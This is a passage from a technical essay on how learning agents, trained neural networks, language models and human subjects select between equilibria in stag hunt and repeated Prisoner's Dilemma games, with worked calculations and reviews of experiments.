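Low, constant exploration leaves both equilibria in place but can still move learners between them. In 1993 Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, studied populations whose members occasionally make mistakes. As the mistakes become rarer, the population spends almost all its time at one equilibrium, which economists call stochastically stable. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) summarizes Young's result that in games with two players, two actions and two strict equilibria, the stochastically stable equilibrium is the risk-dominant one.

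The reason is the number of errors needed to move the agents from one equilibrium to the other. Suppose 30 agents play the running example. In every period, each agent chooses the best reply to what the other 29 did in the last period, but with probability ε it makes an error and chooses the other action. Stag is the best reply if at least 20 of the other 29 chose it.

If everyone is hunting hares, 21 agents must err at once to move the population to Stag. With only 20 errors, each accidental stag hunter sees just 19 other stag hunters and goes back to Hare. If everyone is hunting the stag, 10 simultaneous errors are enough to move the population to Hare.

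| Error rate | Average wait to leave Stag | Average wait to leave Hare |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 860,000 periods | 2.3 × 10²⁰ periods |
| 1% | 4.0 × 10¹² periods | 7.6 × 10³⁴ periods |

Both waits grow as errors become rarer, but the wait to leave Hare grows far faster because it requires 21 simultaneous errors, compared with 10 for leaving Stag. Even at an error rate of 5%, the population spends about four parts in 10¹⁵ of its time at Stag.

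Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability...*, turned this count into a general method. The radius of an equilibrium's basin is the smallest number of errors that can move the population out of it. The coradius is the number of errors needed to enter the basin from the worst starting point outside it. If the radius is larger than the coradius, the equilibrium is stochastically stable, and the wait to reach it is at most on the order of 1/ε raised to the power of the coradius. In the example, Hare has a radius of 21 and a coradius of 10.

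Ellison's second measure, the modified coradius, accounts for stable intermediate states between equilibria. If a move takes four simultaneous errors and the error rate is 1%, the wait is on the order of 100 million periods. If two simultaneous errors take the population to one of these states and two more complete the move, each step takes only about 10,000 periods.

In this model, only a basin's width, measured in errors, matters. The model therefore selects the equilibrium with the larger basin on the line between no stag hunters and all stag hunters. In a symmetric game with two actions, this is the risk-dominant equilibrium.

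### Errors that depend on their cost

An agent may be less likely to make a mistake when the mistake would lower its payoff more. Log-linear learning, which Lawrence Blume introduced in 1993, includes this effect. One agent at a time reconsiders its action while the other keeps its current action. The reconsidering agent picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(*β* × payoff), where *β* is the inverse of the noise, so a high *β* means few mistakes.

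For two agents in the running example, we can work out the long-run shares by comparing traffic in the two directions. At (Stag, Stag), the agent that reconsiders gets 4 from Stag and 3 from Hare, so the odds against a switch are e^*β* to 1. If it does switch, its next chance to reconsider offers the same two payoffs and the same odds, now in favour of going back. For the traffic to balance, the pair must spend e^*β* times as long at (Stag, Stag) as at a given mismatch. At (Hare, Hare) the payoffs are 2 and 0, so the pair spends e^(2*β*) times as long there as at the mismatch. The four outcomes thus have these weights:

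| Outcome | Weight | Share at *β* = 0.5 | Share at *β* = 2 | Share at *β* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both Stag | e^*β* | 0.259 | 0.115 | 0.00005 |
| Both Hare | e^(2*β*) | 0.427 | 0.853 | 0.99995 |
| Each mismatch | 1 | 0.157 | 0.016 | 0.000000002 |

The exponents are *β* times the deviation losses, 1 and 2. They also match the heights of the potential Φ from the replicator analysis. Unlike learners under the replicator dynamics, log-linear learners occasionally move downhill on Φ, so in the long run they find its higher peak, Hare.

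Garrido-Merchán computes the same shares for a stag hunt with different payoffs but the same deviation losses. He concludes that independent learners that keep exploring select the equilibrium most robust to a partner's mistakes, and that more data, a larger network or longer training will not change this. His conclusion holds for log-linear learning but not for noisy learners in general, because other kinds of noise can lead them to select Stag.

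### Kinds of noise that favour Stag

In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (October 2026), how often a player explores depends on how well the player is doing. The paper's main theorem concerns players who explore less when they expect a higher payoff. In the long run, they reach the equilibria that minimize the exploration rate of whichever player explores most. If expected payoff affects every player's exploration in the same way, these are the equilibria at which the worst-off player's expected payoff is highest.

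In the running example, this criterion selects Stag because the worst-off player gets 4 there and only 2 at Hare. The process tends to leave bad outcomes because dissatisfied players keep experimenting, while satisfied players rarely do. Unlike log-linear learning, it responds to the level of the payoffs. If we subtract 3 from each hunter's payoff whenever the partner plays Stag, the best replies stay the same, but the worst-off player now gets 1 at Stag and 2 at Hare, so the criterion selects Hare. The process also doesn't always select the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. For example, it favours an equilibrium that gives each player 2 over one that gives them 5 and 1. If exploration depends on value differently for different players, the process can favour other equilibria.

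Attitudes to risk can also reverse the selection. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) studies learners with a parameter, also written *β* but unrelated to the inverse noise above, that makes them more willing to gamble as it rises. In games like the stag hunt, the payoff-dominant equilibrium is the stochastically stable one above a critical value of this parameter. Below that value, the equilibrium whose action has the better worst case is stable instead. An agent of this kind judges an action by the average of e^(*β* × payoff). For the running example, the switch comes where Stag and Hare are equally attractive against a partner who picks at random:

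e^(4*β*) + 1 = e^(3*β*) + e^(2*β*)

The only nonzero solution is *β* ≈ 0.28. Learners that ignore risk, with *β* near 0, therefore end at Hare, and Stag is the long-run outcome only if learners clearly favor risk.

An older counterexample needs neither. *Muddling Through* (Binmore and Samuelson, 1994) models agents who are bad at learning, rather than good learners who occasionally slip. From time to time, an agent compares its recent payoff, plus random noise, with a fixed aspiration. If the payoff falls short, the agent copies a randomly chosen member of the population, with a small chance of adopting the opposite action by mistake.

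Suppose an agent gives up with probability (4 − payoff)/4. In the running example, this is 0 after a joint stag hunt, 1 after a lone one, 1/4 for Hare against Stag and 1/2 when both choose Hare. The population changes by one agent at a time, so it must pass through every mix between one equilibrium and the other, and the probabilities of these steps multiply. Binmore and Samuelson show that a large population with rare copying mistakes selects the action for which the logarithm of the probability of giving up, averaged over all mixes, is lower.

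For the running example, both averages are exactly −1, so the process favours neither equilibrium. A small improvement in the payoff for hunting the stag alone breaks the tie:

| Payoff for Stag alone | Threshold | Risk-dominant | Average logarithm, Stag and Hare | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | Hare | −1.00 and −1.00 | neither |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | Hare | −1.13 and −1.00 | Stag |
| 1 | 0.50 | neither | −1.29 and −1.00 | Stag |

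In the middle row, Hare is risk-dominant and has the wider basin, but the population ends up at Stag. The last row is equivalent to Binmore and Samuelson's example. They explain the result by the strength of the pull toward equilibrium inside each basin. In Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model, a population leaves a basin in a single jump, so only the basin's width matters. Here it has to move out gradually against the pull, which is very strong near Stag because successful stag hunters almost never abandon Stag.

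The result is sensitive to the details of learning. If the chance of giving up is (4.5 − payoff)/4.5, successful stag hunters quit one time in nine, and Hare wins narrowly in the middle row. So even for a fixed game, predicting the long-run outcome requires knowing how the noise in learning depends on payoffs.

### Will a training run last long enough?

All these predictions concern where a process spends its time once it has run long enough that its starting point no longer matters. A computer that simulates a million periods a second would have to run for about seven million years before the 30 agents with an error rate of 5% left Hare. *Coalitional stochastic stability* credits Ellison with pointing out in 1993 that such waits can be extremely long.

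Binmore and Samuelson distinguish the *long* run, in which a population reaches an equilibrium determined by its starting point, from the *ultralong* run, in which shocks have moved it between equilibria many times. In the long run, their process approximately follows the replicator dynamics. A training run that ends before the first jump between equilibria belongs to the long run, so the basins of attraction predict its outcome better than stochastic stability does.

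But the wait can be much shorter. Binmore and Samuelson compare their process with that of Kandori, Mailath and Rob in a population of 100 with an error rate of one in a thousand. In the older model, the easier move between equilibria takes 33 simultaneous errors, and the expected wait is about 1.7 × 10⁷² periods. In Binmore and Samuelson's model, the expected wait is about 300,000 periods, because the population needs only one error to leave a state in which everyone plays the same action. The noise in ordinary learning can then move it to the other equilibrium.

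The speed of the move from Stag to Hare also depends on who meets whom. In a ring, each of the 30 agents hunts only with its two neighbours, again replying to what they did in the last period. An agent with one neighbour at Stag and one at Hare chooses Hare, as it would against a partner who picks at random. If two adjacent agents err at the same time, Hare spreads by one agent in each direction every period and, barring further errors, takes over the ring in 14 periods. With an error rate of 5%, some pair of neighbours errs together in about one period in 14. The move therefore takes a few dozen periods, compared with 860,000 when everyone met everyone. Stag cannot spread in the same way, because an agent chooses Stag only if both neighbours did in the last period.

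A short run of bad luck can move a pair of Q-learners from Stag to Hare. Suppose both favour Stag, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a 10% chance of acting at random. Each then plays Stag 95% of the time, and the estimates settle around 3.8 for Stag and 2.95 for Hare. Three failed hunts in a row lower the estimate for Stag to 2.77, below the estimate for Hare. Each agent can expect such a run about once in 8,000 rounds. When it switches to Hare, its partner's hunts start to fail, and the partner usually switches too.

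If both agents favour Hare, the estimates settle around 0.2 for Stag and 2.05 for Hare. An agent tries Stag only about once in 20 rounds, and each try has a 5% chance of success. It needs about seven successes in a row to switch to Stag, which takes about 26 billion rounds. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026), which studies the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, attributes the time learners spend at an equilibrium to the size of the fluctuations there and the height of the barrier they must overcome to leave. In the stag hunt, both factors make Stag less stable than Hare. The gap between the estimates is only 0.85 at Stag, compared with 1.85 at Hare, and the estimate for Stag fluctuates more when the agents play it all the time.

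A run of a million rounds is much longer than these two agents typically need to lose Stag, but far too short for them to return to it by chance. This depends heavily on the learning rate. At 0.01 instead of 0.1, an agent would have to see 26 failures in a row before abandoning Stag, which in practice never happens, so the pair stays at whichever equilibrium its starting point led to. If exploration falls to zero during training, as in the schedules of Leonardos and Piliouras, the partner's random failures stop, and a pair still at Stag stays there.

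## What trained agents and people do in stag hunts

A basin shows where a pair of learners will end up from a given starting point, so to predict a training run, we also need to know where new agents start.

### From a new network to Hare

For policy-gradient agents, the explanation has three steps:

1. A new network gives both actions nearly the same score, so it plays each about half the time.
2. Against such a partner, Stag earns 2 on average and Hare earns 2.5, so each agent shifts towards Hare.
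3. Each shift lowers the value of Stag for the other agent. When both have fallen to a 0.4 probability of Stag, Stag earns 1.6 and Hare 2.4, so the gap has grown from 0.5 to 0.8.

Each step can be tested. Agents that start with a strong preference for Stag should keep it. Agents that start by choosing at random should learn Stag if the threshold is well below 1/2. An agent whose partner always hunts stag should learn to do the same.

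The first step also explains why the area of a basin is a poor guide to a network's chance of success. New networks start close to the centre of the square, not evenly across it. Suppose each agent's starting probability of Stag follows a bell curve around 0.5. Under plain gradient ascent, a pair reaches Stag if its two probabilities add up to more than twice the threshold, which gives these chances:

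| Threshold | Stag's share of the square | Chance of Stag if starts have a standard deviation of 0.1 | Same, with 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 60% | 76% | 92% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.55 | 41% | 24% | 8% |
| 0.60 | 32% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 2/3 | 22% | 0.9% | about 1 in 800,000 |

The more tightly the starting points cluster, the more the outcome depends on whether the threshold is above or below 1/2. Shcherbinin and colleagues spread starting points evenly over the square and found 27% for ordinary policy gradient. Experiments like this measure the size of the basin, not what new networks will do.

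A new Q-learner can strongly favour one action even when its first estimates of the two actions' values are almost equal, because it mostly picks the action with the higher estimate. If each agent is equally likely to favour either action, both favour Stag in a quarter of pairs. That may be why about a quarter of the pairs that Wang and colleagues trained reached Stag at the mildest penalty.

### A bound and the exact chance

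Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, proved a limit on how often policy gradient finds the better equilibrium. Let ε be the deviation loss at Stag divided by the deviation loss at Hare:

ε = (*a* − *b*) / (*d* − *c*)

If ε is below 1 and both starting probabilities are uniformly random, their Theorem 1 puts the chance of reaching Stag at no more than

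(2ε + ε²) / (1 + 2ε + ε²)

The bound follows from the threshold, which is 1/(1 + ε). If both agents start below it, both move towards Hare, so at least one must start above it for the pair to reach Stag. The probability that at least one does is 1 − 1/(1 + ε)², which is the bound.

The bound is loose because it counts every pair on opposite sides of the threshold as a success, and most of those pairs end at Hare. Their rule is plain gradient ascent, for which Stag's exact share of the square is 2(1 − p*)². With a threshold of 1/(1 + ε), that becomes

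2ε² / (1 + ε)²

Tang and colleagues used games with *a* = 4, *b* = 3 and *d* = 1, and made the payoff for hunting the stag alone progressively worse:

| Payoff for Stag alone | ε | Threshold | Bound | Exact chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1/6 | 0.857 | 27% | 4.1% |
| −20 | 1/21 | 0.955 | 8.9% | 0.41% |
| −50 | 1/51 | 0.981 | 3.8% | 0.07% |
| −100 | 1/101 | 0.990 | 2.0% | 0.02% |

Tang and colleagues note that the number of training restarts needed to find Stag must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε. The exact chance of success implies that it grows in proportion to 1/ε². With a payoff of −100, the bound gives an average of at least about 51 restarts, while the exact average is about 5,200.

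They then trained agents on these four games with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy, using 10 random seeds per game. The agents rarely reached Stag, and did so less often as the penalty grew. Ten runs are too few to measure a 4% chance of reaching Stag, because even if the formula were exactly right, all ten would fail to reach it about two times in three.

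Tang and colleagues justify the uniform start on the grounds that random initialization is standard in reinforcement learning. But researchers usually randomize the network's weights, which doesn't produce uniformly random policies. A pair that starts at 0.5 each is far from the boundary in all four games, so even the exact chance is probably too high for new networks. Any successes would then have to come from noise in the updates or from an unusual start.

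### When the threshold is exactly one half

If the threshold is 1/2, random starts are on the boundary and the three steps favour neither action. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) used such a game, with payoffs of 3 for hunting stag together, 0 for hunting stag alone, 2 for choosing Hare against Stag and 1 when both choose Hare. The study paired three kinds of agent: ordinary Q-learners, Q-learners that weigh losses and probabilities as people tend to, and players that know the payoffs and expect the partner to make the best reply.

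Most pairings reached Stag, and the lower threshold than in the running example doesn't fully explain this. A player of the third kind always hunts the stag because it expects its partner to match its choice, so it compares a payoff of 3 for Stag with 1 for Hare. Three of the six pairings include such a player, and a learner paired with it does best by hunting the stag too. These pairings support the third step of the explanation, because Stag keeps its value when the partner keeps choosing it.

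Pairs of ordinary Q-learners settled on Hare in all three versions of the one-off game. The versions differed only in how the humanlike agents judged gains and losses, so for these pairs they were repeats of one experiment. The Q-learners may favour Hare because of noise. Both actions average 1.5 against a partner who picks at random, but Stag yields 0 or 3 while Hare yields 1 or 2, so the estimate for Stag fluctuates more. After a few failed hunts, an agent tries Stag less often, so it is slow to correct an estimate that is too low. It corrects an estimate that is too high sooner because it keeps choosing Stag.

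Risk aversion also pushes learners toward the worse equilibrium. In the changing stag hunt of *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), the least risk-averse agents reached the better equilibrium, with team returns near 60, while the most risk-averse ones got about 20. But when the researchers made the partner's behaviour noisy, the cautious agents kept most of their returns, while the returns of the stag hunters fell sharply.

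### When hunting takes skill

In a simulated world, an agent has to find the stag and arrive together with its partner, whereas in a payoff table it hunts the stag just by picking an action. Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, trained pairs of independent PPO agents on a five-by-five grid with one stag and two plants in place of hares. Agents earned 25 each if they were on the stag's cell at the same time, but an agent there alone lost 1. An agent that reached a plant earned 2. An episode ended once both agents had received a reward.

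They built eight versions of this world. The agents' starting places were either fixed or random, and so was the stag's. The stag either approached the nearest agent or wandered at random. In five versions, the agents learned to hunt together much of the time. In the other three, all with a wandering stag, their combined reward rarely exceeded 4, the amount that two plant gatherers earn.

Yasir and colleagues conclude that complexity, which they measure by the amount of randomness, drives agents to the worse equilibrium. Their results fit a narrower claim, since the stag moved randomly in every failure but the number of random elements did not predict whether agents failed. Agents failed when only the stag's movement was random, but succeeded when its starting place was also random. They also succeeded when all the starting places were random but the stag came to them.

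They also describe gathering plants as the risk-dominant equilibrium, but with these payoffs hunting is risk-dominant. The deviation losses are 23 at the stag equilibrium and 3 at the gathering equilibrium, so the threshold is 3/26, or about 0.12. When Yasir and colleagues matched trained hunters with trained gatherers in the three difficult versions, the average rewards gave similar thresholds, between 0.10 and 0.19. An agent whose partner was a competent hunter half the time should therefore have learned to hunt.

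The explanation probably fails here at its first step. A new network on a grid picks each *movement* about equally often, but that doesn't mean it hunts stag competently half the time. As a rough estimate, a partner that moves at random is on any given cell one time in 25, or 4%. This is well below the 12% threshold, so the pair starts on the Hare side even though Stag is the safer choice between trained agents. If the stag approaches, the agents only need to stay close together and wait.

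Yasir and colleagues also trained a single PPO policy to control both agents and maximize their total reward, and it did poorly in the same three versions. Uncertainty about a partner and selfish interest in plants can't explain this failure, so much of the difficulty must lie in discovering the joint hunt. Training the independent agents for 12,000 iterations instead of 1,000, with tuned settings, did not help either.

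Yasir and colleagues got agents to hunt together by changing how training started. For the first 500 iterations, they removed the reward for plants and subtracted 0.5 from the agents' reward at every time step. They then restored the original rewards and trained the agents for another 500 iterations. The agents kept hunting and received far higher rewards than plants alone would give. The final game and the learning method were the same as before, but the agents entered the game already knowing how to hunt together.

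Tang and colleagues trained agents on a similar grid in a game called Monster-Hunt. The prey approached the nearest agent, as in the easier worlds of Yasir and colleagues, but each agent gained only 5 from a joint catch, lost 2 for meeting the prey alone and gained 2 from an apple. Treated as a single choice, this game has a threshold of 4/7, or about 0.57. Agents trained with ordinary policy gradient failed to discover the joint hunt, even with advanced exploration methods. The contrast suggests that payoffs still matter when the prey is easy to meet, though the worlds differ in other ways too. In Monster-Hunt, for example, the prey and apples reappear after agents take them.

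Policy gradient also failed in their game Escalation. Two agents earn a point each for every step they take together onto a lit square. If one leaves, the other loses 0.9 points for each step they had taken together. This penalty grows the longer they cooperate, so the partner has to be increasingly reliable for the next step to be worth taking.

### Language models trained by reward

A language model starts reinforcement learning with preferences between actions that it learned from text, and these depend on how the prompt describes the game. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of small language models with PPO on a stag hunt. Their game differs from the running example only in paying 1 instead of 2 when both choose Hare, which makes the threshold 1/2. The models played 20 rounds per episode, saw the previous round's actions and answered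 with a single letter.

Nine of ten pairs ended at Hare, and the average reward was 1.30 a round. If each run had been a fair coin toss, nine or more would have ended at Hare only about 1% of the time. The models may have been more likely to choose Hare from the start, or the greater noise in Stag's rewards may have moved them toward it, as it may have with the Q-learners.

The same researchers found clearer evidence that initial behaviour affects the outcome in Chicken, a game in which each player wants to go straight while the other swerves. It has two pure equilibria, one favouring each player. They gave Player 1 extra information about earlier rounds, and it got its preferred equilibrium in 80% of runs. Initial behaviour, rather than the information, may explain this result, because Player 1 was already going straight while Player 2 swerved in 40% of rounds at the beginning of training.

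Changing the arbitrary letters that stood for Player 2's actions from S and G to N and M reversed the outcome. After the change, 46% of the early rounds had the opposite pattern, and every run ended at the equilibrium that Player 1 liked least. The payoffs, the learning method and the extra information stayed the same. Each condition had only five runs.

Language models might be cooperative enough to start on the better side of the boundary. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested models from seven families in a game close to the stag hunt, without training them on it. A player could take a sure payoff or join a group project that paid a little more if enough others joined and nothing if they didn't. Copies of each model played for 200 rounds and could see up to 40 past rounds.

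| Bonus for a successful project | Needed chance of success | Base models that joined | After instruction training | After further preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.71 | 87% | 81% | 85% |
| 20% | 0.83 | 86% | 78% | 80% |
| 10% | 0.91 | 87% | 72% | 70% |
| 5% | 0.95 | 87% | 75% | 76% |

The last three columns give the average share of decisions to join. All are far above the one half expected of a new network. But if success depended on a single partner who joined 87% of the time, joining would be the better choice only at the two larger bonuses. The base models also joined about equally often at every bonus, which seems to reflect a general tendency to join more than an assessment of risk.

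Reward training can remove such habits. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open language models with a policy-gradient method that compares each game's reward with those of similar games. The models started with cooperative tendencies but ended up playing greedily in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in two games about dividing items. None of these games is a stag hunt. A cooperative start gives no protection in the Prisoner's Dilemma unless the agents learn to reward and punish each other over time, but it should last in a stag hunt if it is far enough above the threshold.

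### People

Early laboratory experiments on people seemed to disagree. Cooper and colleagues concluded in 1992 that coordination always fails, while Schmidt and colleagues reported in 2003 that people chose Stag more often than not. For *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (2020), Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim combined the data from eight such experiments, with 970 participants, and then ran their own.

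They measure the size of Stag's basin as 1 − p*, the highest chance of meeting a Hare player at which Stag is still worth choosing. This is the basin's length in a single population, not its area in the square.

In the earlier experiments, people chose Stag more often when its basin was larger, and this relationship grew stronger with experience. By the eighth round, whether Stag was risk-dominant did not detectably improve predictions of people's choices once the analysis included basin size. Some groups coordinated perfectly on Stag even when Hare was risk-dominant.

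But basin size leaves much of the variation in people's choices unexplained. Among games with basin sizes between 0.1 and 0.5, the share of people choosing Stag in the eighth round ranged from 0% to 90%. Some of this variation reflects how often the same two people expected to meet.

In the new experiment, each participant played 16 stag hunts at once on a single screen, for 15 rounds, with a new partner every round. A joint stag hunt always paid 90 and joint Hare always paid 60, while the payoffs for a mismatch varied. Nine of the 16 games show the pattern:

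| Threshold | Payoff for Stag alone | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 40 | 84% | 97% |
| 0.38 | 20 | 73% | 91% |
| 0.43 | 10 | 63% | 57% |
| 0.44 | 40 | 73% | 84% |
| 0.47 | 20 | 59% | 40% |
| 0.55 | 30 | 56% | 36% |
| 0.67 | 10 | 44% | 10% |
| 0.80 | 40 | 60% | 50% |
| 0.91 | 10 | 40% | 9% |

In the game with a threshold of 0.67, each deviation loss is 25 times as large as in the running example. People started out only slightly less likely to choose Stag than an untrained network would be, and after 15 rounds nine in ten chose Hare.

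Unlike untrained networks, people consider the payoffs before their first move, so their starting point changes with the game. Their choices also seem to depend on more than the threshold. The games at 0.43 and 0.44 have nearly equal thresholds, but people chose Stag much more often in the one that pays a lone stag hunter 40 than in the one that pays 10. The game at 0.80, where half the participants were still choosing Stag at the end, also pays a lone stag hunter 40.

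In a single large population, Stag should spread only if its share starts above the threshold. This rule correctly predicts whether Stag became more or less common between the first and last rounds in 13 of the 16 games. In the other three, Stag started less than 20 percentage points above its threshold but still declined. Risk dominance correctly predicts the direction in 14 games.

Basin size is more useful for predicting how many people will choose Stag, but in this experiment that was mainly true of games where Stag was risk-dominant. Stag's final share in those games ranged from 40% to 97%. Where Hare was risk-dominant, the size of Stag's basin made little difference.

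Averages also hide differences between groups. In the game with a threshold of 0.43, one session rose above 90% Stag while another fell below 20%. Groups that start near a boundary should diverge like this.

To check whether fear of risk explained the results, Dal Bó and colleagues paid some participants in lottery tickets, a method meant to make people indifferent to risk. By the last round, these participants behaved no differently from the others.

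Whether people played one game or many mattered more. In a game with a threshold of 0.62, Stag's share fell from 47% to 20% among people who played all 16 games together. People who played only that game chose Stag more often from the first round, and its share rose to a high level with experience, even though Hare was risk-dominant. Adding three intermediate actions left this pattern much the same, so the number of options on the screen does not seem to explain the difference.

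## Repeated play and memory

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. If the same two players meet repeatedly and remember the last round, each can make cooperation depend on what the other did. Mutual cooperation can then be an equilibrium alongside permanent defection, and learners face the same selection problem as in the stag hunt.

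### From a dilemma to a stag hunt

Take these payoffs to one player for a single round:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0.8 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 0.2 |

Defecting earns 0.2 more in either column. Suppose each player commits to one of two strategies for endless rounds. All-Defect always defects. Grim Trigger cooperates until someone defects, and defects from then on. The discount factor γ is the weight a player gives to a reward one round later, relative to the same reward now.

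Two Grim Trigger players earn 0.8 in every round. A defector who meets Grim Trigger earns 1 once and 0.2 in every later round. Averaged over all rounds with the discount weights, the payoffs are:

| | Partner plays Grim Trigger | Partner plays All-Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim Trigger** | 0.8 | 0.2γ |
| **All-Defect** | 1 − 0.8γ | 0.2 |

All-Defect is always an equilibrium. Grim Trigger is also an equilibrium if 0.8 > 1 − 0.8γ, which means γ > 1/4. When γ is above 1/4, the game is a stag hunt, with Grim Trigger as Stag and All-Defect as Hare, and its threshold probability is (1 − γ)/(3γ).

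At γ = 1/3, the threshold is 2/3 and the deviation losses are in the ratio 1 to 2, as in the running example. Under the replicator dynamics, 26.4% of starting points would therefore lead to Grim Trigger. At γ = 0.9, the threshold is 0.04. Grim Trigger becomes risk-dominant when γ exceeds 0.4, and *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) cites earlier work that uses risk dominance to explain why cooperation emerges.

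### Too impatient or too patient

Learning agents explore and learn what to do after each outcome they can remember, rather than choosing between two ready-made strategies. In *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues have each agent remember only whether both players cooperated in the last round. This allows four strategies: All-Defect, All-Cooperate, a one-round version of Grim Trigger that cooperates only after mutual cooperation, and what they call Anti-Grim Trigger, which cooperates only after someone has defected.

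Each agent picks an action at random with probability ε. With ε = 0.2, it does the opposite of what its strategy prescribes in one round out of ten. Cooperating always costs 0.2 immediately. The possible benefit is that both players cooperate, which makes the next round a more profitable one. A Grim Trigger partner cooperates with probability 0.9 after mutual cooperation and 0.1 otherwise. Grim Trigger is an equilibrium when the expected benefit exceeds 0.2 in the first situation but not in the second:

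| Discount factor | Benefit after mutual cooperation | Benefit after a defection | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.01 | All-Defect |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.04 | All-Defect and Grim Trigger |
| 0.9 | 1.39 | 0.15 | All-Defect and Grim Trigger |
| 0.98 | 1.96 | 0.22 | All-Defect |

Martucci and colleagues' formulas give γ = 0.338 and γ = 0.962 as the limits of coexistence. Below the lower limit, agents give future rewards too little weight to keep cooperating. Above the upper limit, an agent facing Grim Trigger gives them so much weight that it keeps cooperating even after a defection, in case its partner explores at the same moment. All-Cooperate is then the best response to Grim Trigger, but All-Defect is the best response to All-Cooperate, so only All-Defect is stable. (The paper's list of contributions describes cooperation as the unique outcome above the upper limit, but its Proposition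 14 gives All-Defect as the only equilibrium.) Without exploration, the limits are 0.25 and 1, as in the simpler game above.

### Why the size of the update matters

In the learning rule of Martucci and colleagues, both agents keep their strategies fixed for a batch of rounds. During the batch, each agent estimates the value of every action against the partner's current strategy, allowing for its own future exploration. When the batch ends, it moves the values that guide its choices a fraction α of the way towards the new estimates. With a fixed probability, called inertia, it skips this update. With large enough batches, the agents reach an equilibrium with probability as close to 1 as desired, both in this game and in a wider class of games.

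If α is 1, an agent that updates switches at once to its best response. In the coexistence range, the best response to Grim Trigger is Grim Trigger, and the best response to anything else is All-Defect. Of the 16 possible pairs of starting strategies, one is already at Grim Trigger. In six others, exactly one agent plays Grim Trigger, and half of these runs end at each equilibrium, depending on which agent is the first to update alone. The other nine pairs end at All-Defect. Grim Trigger's share is therefore (1 + 3)/16, or a quarter.

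A smaller α turns the coin toss into a race. Suppose one agent plays All-Defect and the other Grim Trigger. The defector would gain by switching to Grim Trigger, and its partner would gain by switching to All-Defect. Each agent changes its action only when its stored preference has fallen to zero, and a larger gain pulls the preference down faster. The table follows two agents whose preferences both start at 0.5, with ε = 0.2, α = 0.01 and no skipped updates:

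| | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Defector's gain from switching | 0.16 | 1.19 |
| Grim Trigger player's gain from switching | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Updates before the defector switches | 141 | 35 |
| Updates before the Grim Trigger player switches | 125 | 125 |
| Equilibrium reached | All-Defect | Grim Trigger |
| Share of such starts that reach Grim Trigger | 40% | 92% |

With α = 1, each agent would switch at its first update, so the sizes of the gains would not matter. Slower updating gives the larger gain time to take effect, which enlarges whichever basin the gains favour, whether or not that basin leads to cooperation.

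The shares in the last row are calculated with initial preferences spread evenly over their range. If the action values are spread evenly instead, as in the paper's algorithm, their differences cluster near zero and the shares become 43% and 89%.

Martucci and colleagues prove that Grim Trigger's total basin is between 1/16 and 3/4 for any α and any inertia. The lower bound counts the one pair that can reach only Grim Trigger, which is the pair already there. The upper bound excludes the four pairs in which both agents start with All-Defect or Anti-Grim Trigger, because no sequence of updates leads from them to Grim Trigger. At least a quarter of the starting points therefore lead to defection, even under the most favourable settings.

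They simulated the process with exact action values, running 2,000 trajectories for each combination of settings and using two sets of payoffs. At α = 1, a quarter of the runs reached Grim Trigger, as predicted. As α fell towards zero, the share moved in the direction that the gains favoured, in one case rising from 25% to about 62%. Inertia mattered mainly at intermediate values of α. For runs that started with one agent at All-Defect and the other at Grim Trigger, the theory for very small steps predicted the results well when α was below a half.

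### Grim Trigger rarely cooperates for long

A pair that reaches Grim Trigger may still cooperate very little. With ε = 0.1, each agent departs from its strategy in one round out of 20, so two Grim Trigger players who are cooperating fall back into defection about once in ten rounds. Cooperation resumes only when both cooperate by accident in the same round, which happens once in 400 rounds. Over time, they cooperate with each other in only 2.5% of rounds. In general, this share is ε/4. It falls with less exploration because accidents that restore cooperation become rare faster than accidents that end it.

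Agents that remember both players' last actions can do better. They can learn Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, a strategy of cooperating if both players did the same thing in the last round and defecting otherwise. If one player defects by accident, both defect in the next round and then both cooperate again.

| Strategy of both agents, ε = 0.1 | Rounds in which both cooperate |
|---|---|
| All-Defect | 0.25% |
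| Grim Trigger | 2.5% |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | 82% |

A larger basin of attraction for Win-Stay, Lose-Shift greatly increases cooperation, whereas a larger basin for Grim Trigger increases it only slightly while agents keep exploring.

### When sampling noise helps

Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied agents with this fuller memory. These agents can settle on All-Defect, Grim Trigger or Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, depending on the settings. They first removed all sampling noise, so that every update used exact averages. When agents switched straight to their best responses, at most one starting pair in 64 led to Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, whatever the payoffs. Small steps again made this outcome more likely, with 40–50% of random starting points leading to it when learning and exploration rates were below 0.1.

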